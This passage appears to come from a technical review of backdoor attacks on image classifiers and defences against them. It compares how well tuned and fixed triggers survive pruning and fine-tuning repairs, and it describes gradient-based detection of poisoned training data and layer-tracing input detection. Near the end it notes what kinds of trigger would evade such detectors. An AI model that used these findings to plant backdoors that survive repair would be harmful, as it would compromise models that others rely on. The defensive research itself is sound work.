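Here $a_n(x)$ is the neuron's output on a clean image and $a_n(\tilde x)$ is its output on the same image with the trigger. In backdoored models, some neurons scored much higher on this measure than any neuron in a clean model. A defender can't compute the measure without the trigger, but pruning and fine-tuning can still remove these prominent neurons.

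On CIFAR-10, each of ten earlier attacks failed against at least one of nine repairs. One repair, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the model while shrinking unusually large weights, and it reduced the ASR of all ten attacks to 24% or less. The next table gives average ASRs after repair for the fixed patch and three attacks with tuned triggers. AdvDoor and Narcissus use a substitute model to tune a faint pattern before poisoning the data.

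| Attack | CIFAR-10, four pruning methods | CIFAR-10, five fine-tuning methods | ImageNet subset, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed) | 33.9% | 34.1% | 31.0% |
| AdvDoor (partly tuned) | 44.6% | 57.4% | 86.7% |
| Narcissus (partly tuned) | 84.5% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Input-Aware (jointly tuned) | 0.8% | 4.5% | 33.5% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus survived better than the fixed BadNets patch everywhere, with the largest difference on the 200-class subset of ImageNet. There, FT-SAM left attack success rates of 98.9% for AdvDoor and 83.4% for Narcissus, compared with 2.2% for BadNets. The evidence that defences can repair every earlier attack is therefore strongest on CIFAR-10.

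Xu and colleagues explain that an adversarial pattern already moves images towards the target class, so the attack needs fewer prominent changes to the model. But such a pattern might also fool a clean model, and the main results, like Abad and colleagues' tests of alternative triggers after BAN and NAD, don't include a clean model for comparison.

Input-Aware did worst on CIFAR-10, despite its joint tuning. Matching triggers to images probably requires new connections that a repair can remove.

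The two papers also report different results for Fine-Pruning, which left BadNets at 71.7% in the 2025 tests and 10.4% in *TrojanZoo*. Such a large gap for the same attack and dataset suggests that the training and pruning settings matter as much as the type of trigger.

### Checking the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned images before releasing a model. Yuan and colleagues first train a model on the suspect data. For each image, they compute how changes in an internal layer's activations would affect the score of the image's label, averaged over positions in the picture:

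$$g(x,y)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h_u(x)}.$$

$U$ is the set of positions, $h_u(x)$ is the vector of activations at position $u$, and $f_y$ is the score for label $y$. An image of a real truck and a triggered image of a cat labelled "truck" may have similar activations, but the model reaches that label in different ways, so their gradients tend to point in different directions.

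The defender measures the angle between each image's gradient and that of a known clean image from the same class. Poisoned classes have an unusually wide spread of angles. Within such a class, the defender compares each image with the clean reference and with the image furthest from it:

$$\text{closeness}=\frac{1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}}{(1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}})+(1-\cos\theta_{\text{ref}})}.$$

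An image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean reference and 0.2 to the furthest image has a closeness of about 0.89, so it looks clean. If the two similarities are swapped, its closeness is about 0.11, and the defender removes it.

Across twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, the method found 96.7% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. STRIP found 51.2% and wrongly flagged 10.7%. One attack, LF, uses a smooth adversarial perturbation as its trigger, which resembles a partly tuned trigger. The method found 99.8% of the images LF poisoned.

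Input-Aware was the hardest attack for the new method on CIFAR-10, at 88.3%, but on TinyImageNet the figure was 99.9%. SCAn, an older method that compares how activations are distributed within each class, caught 99.2% of Input-Aware's images on CIFAR-10 but none in two attacks with many target classes. The tests don't include TrojanNN or IMC. The new method needs the training data and at least one trusted image per class, so it can't help someone who has only a downloaded model.

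### Following an input through the layers

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) checks inputs by following their activations through the network. It extends an earlier method, TED, which ranks known clean images at each layer by how close their activations are to the input's, and records the rank of the nearest image from the predicted class. For a real truck, that rank might be 1 at every layer. For a cat with a trigger for "truck", it might be 400 in an early layer, 30 in a later one and 1 just before the output.

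Some poisoning attacks make these paths harder to tell apart. Mo and colleagues therefore use class labels to track the paths in more detail and give more weight to the layers that best separate clean from triggered inputs. They report precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged inputs had a trigger, and an F1 score above 85%. F1 combines precision with the share of triggered inputs that the method catches. A detector with exactly 90% precision and an F1 of 85% would miss about a fifth of triggered inputs.

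The highlighted attacks disguise the poisoned data but don't tune their triggers by gradient. A tuned trigger can make an image from another class imitate the target class's features in a late layer, but the image's early-layer features might still reveal the trigger. A trigger that already resembles the target class in the early layers would be harder to catch this way.
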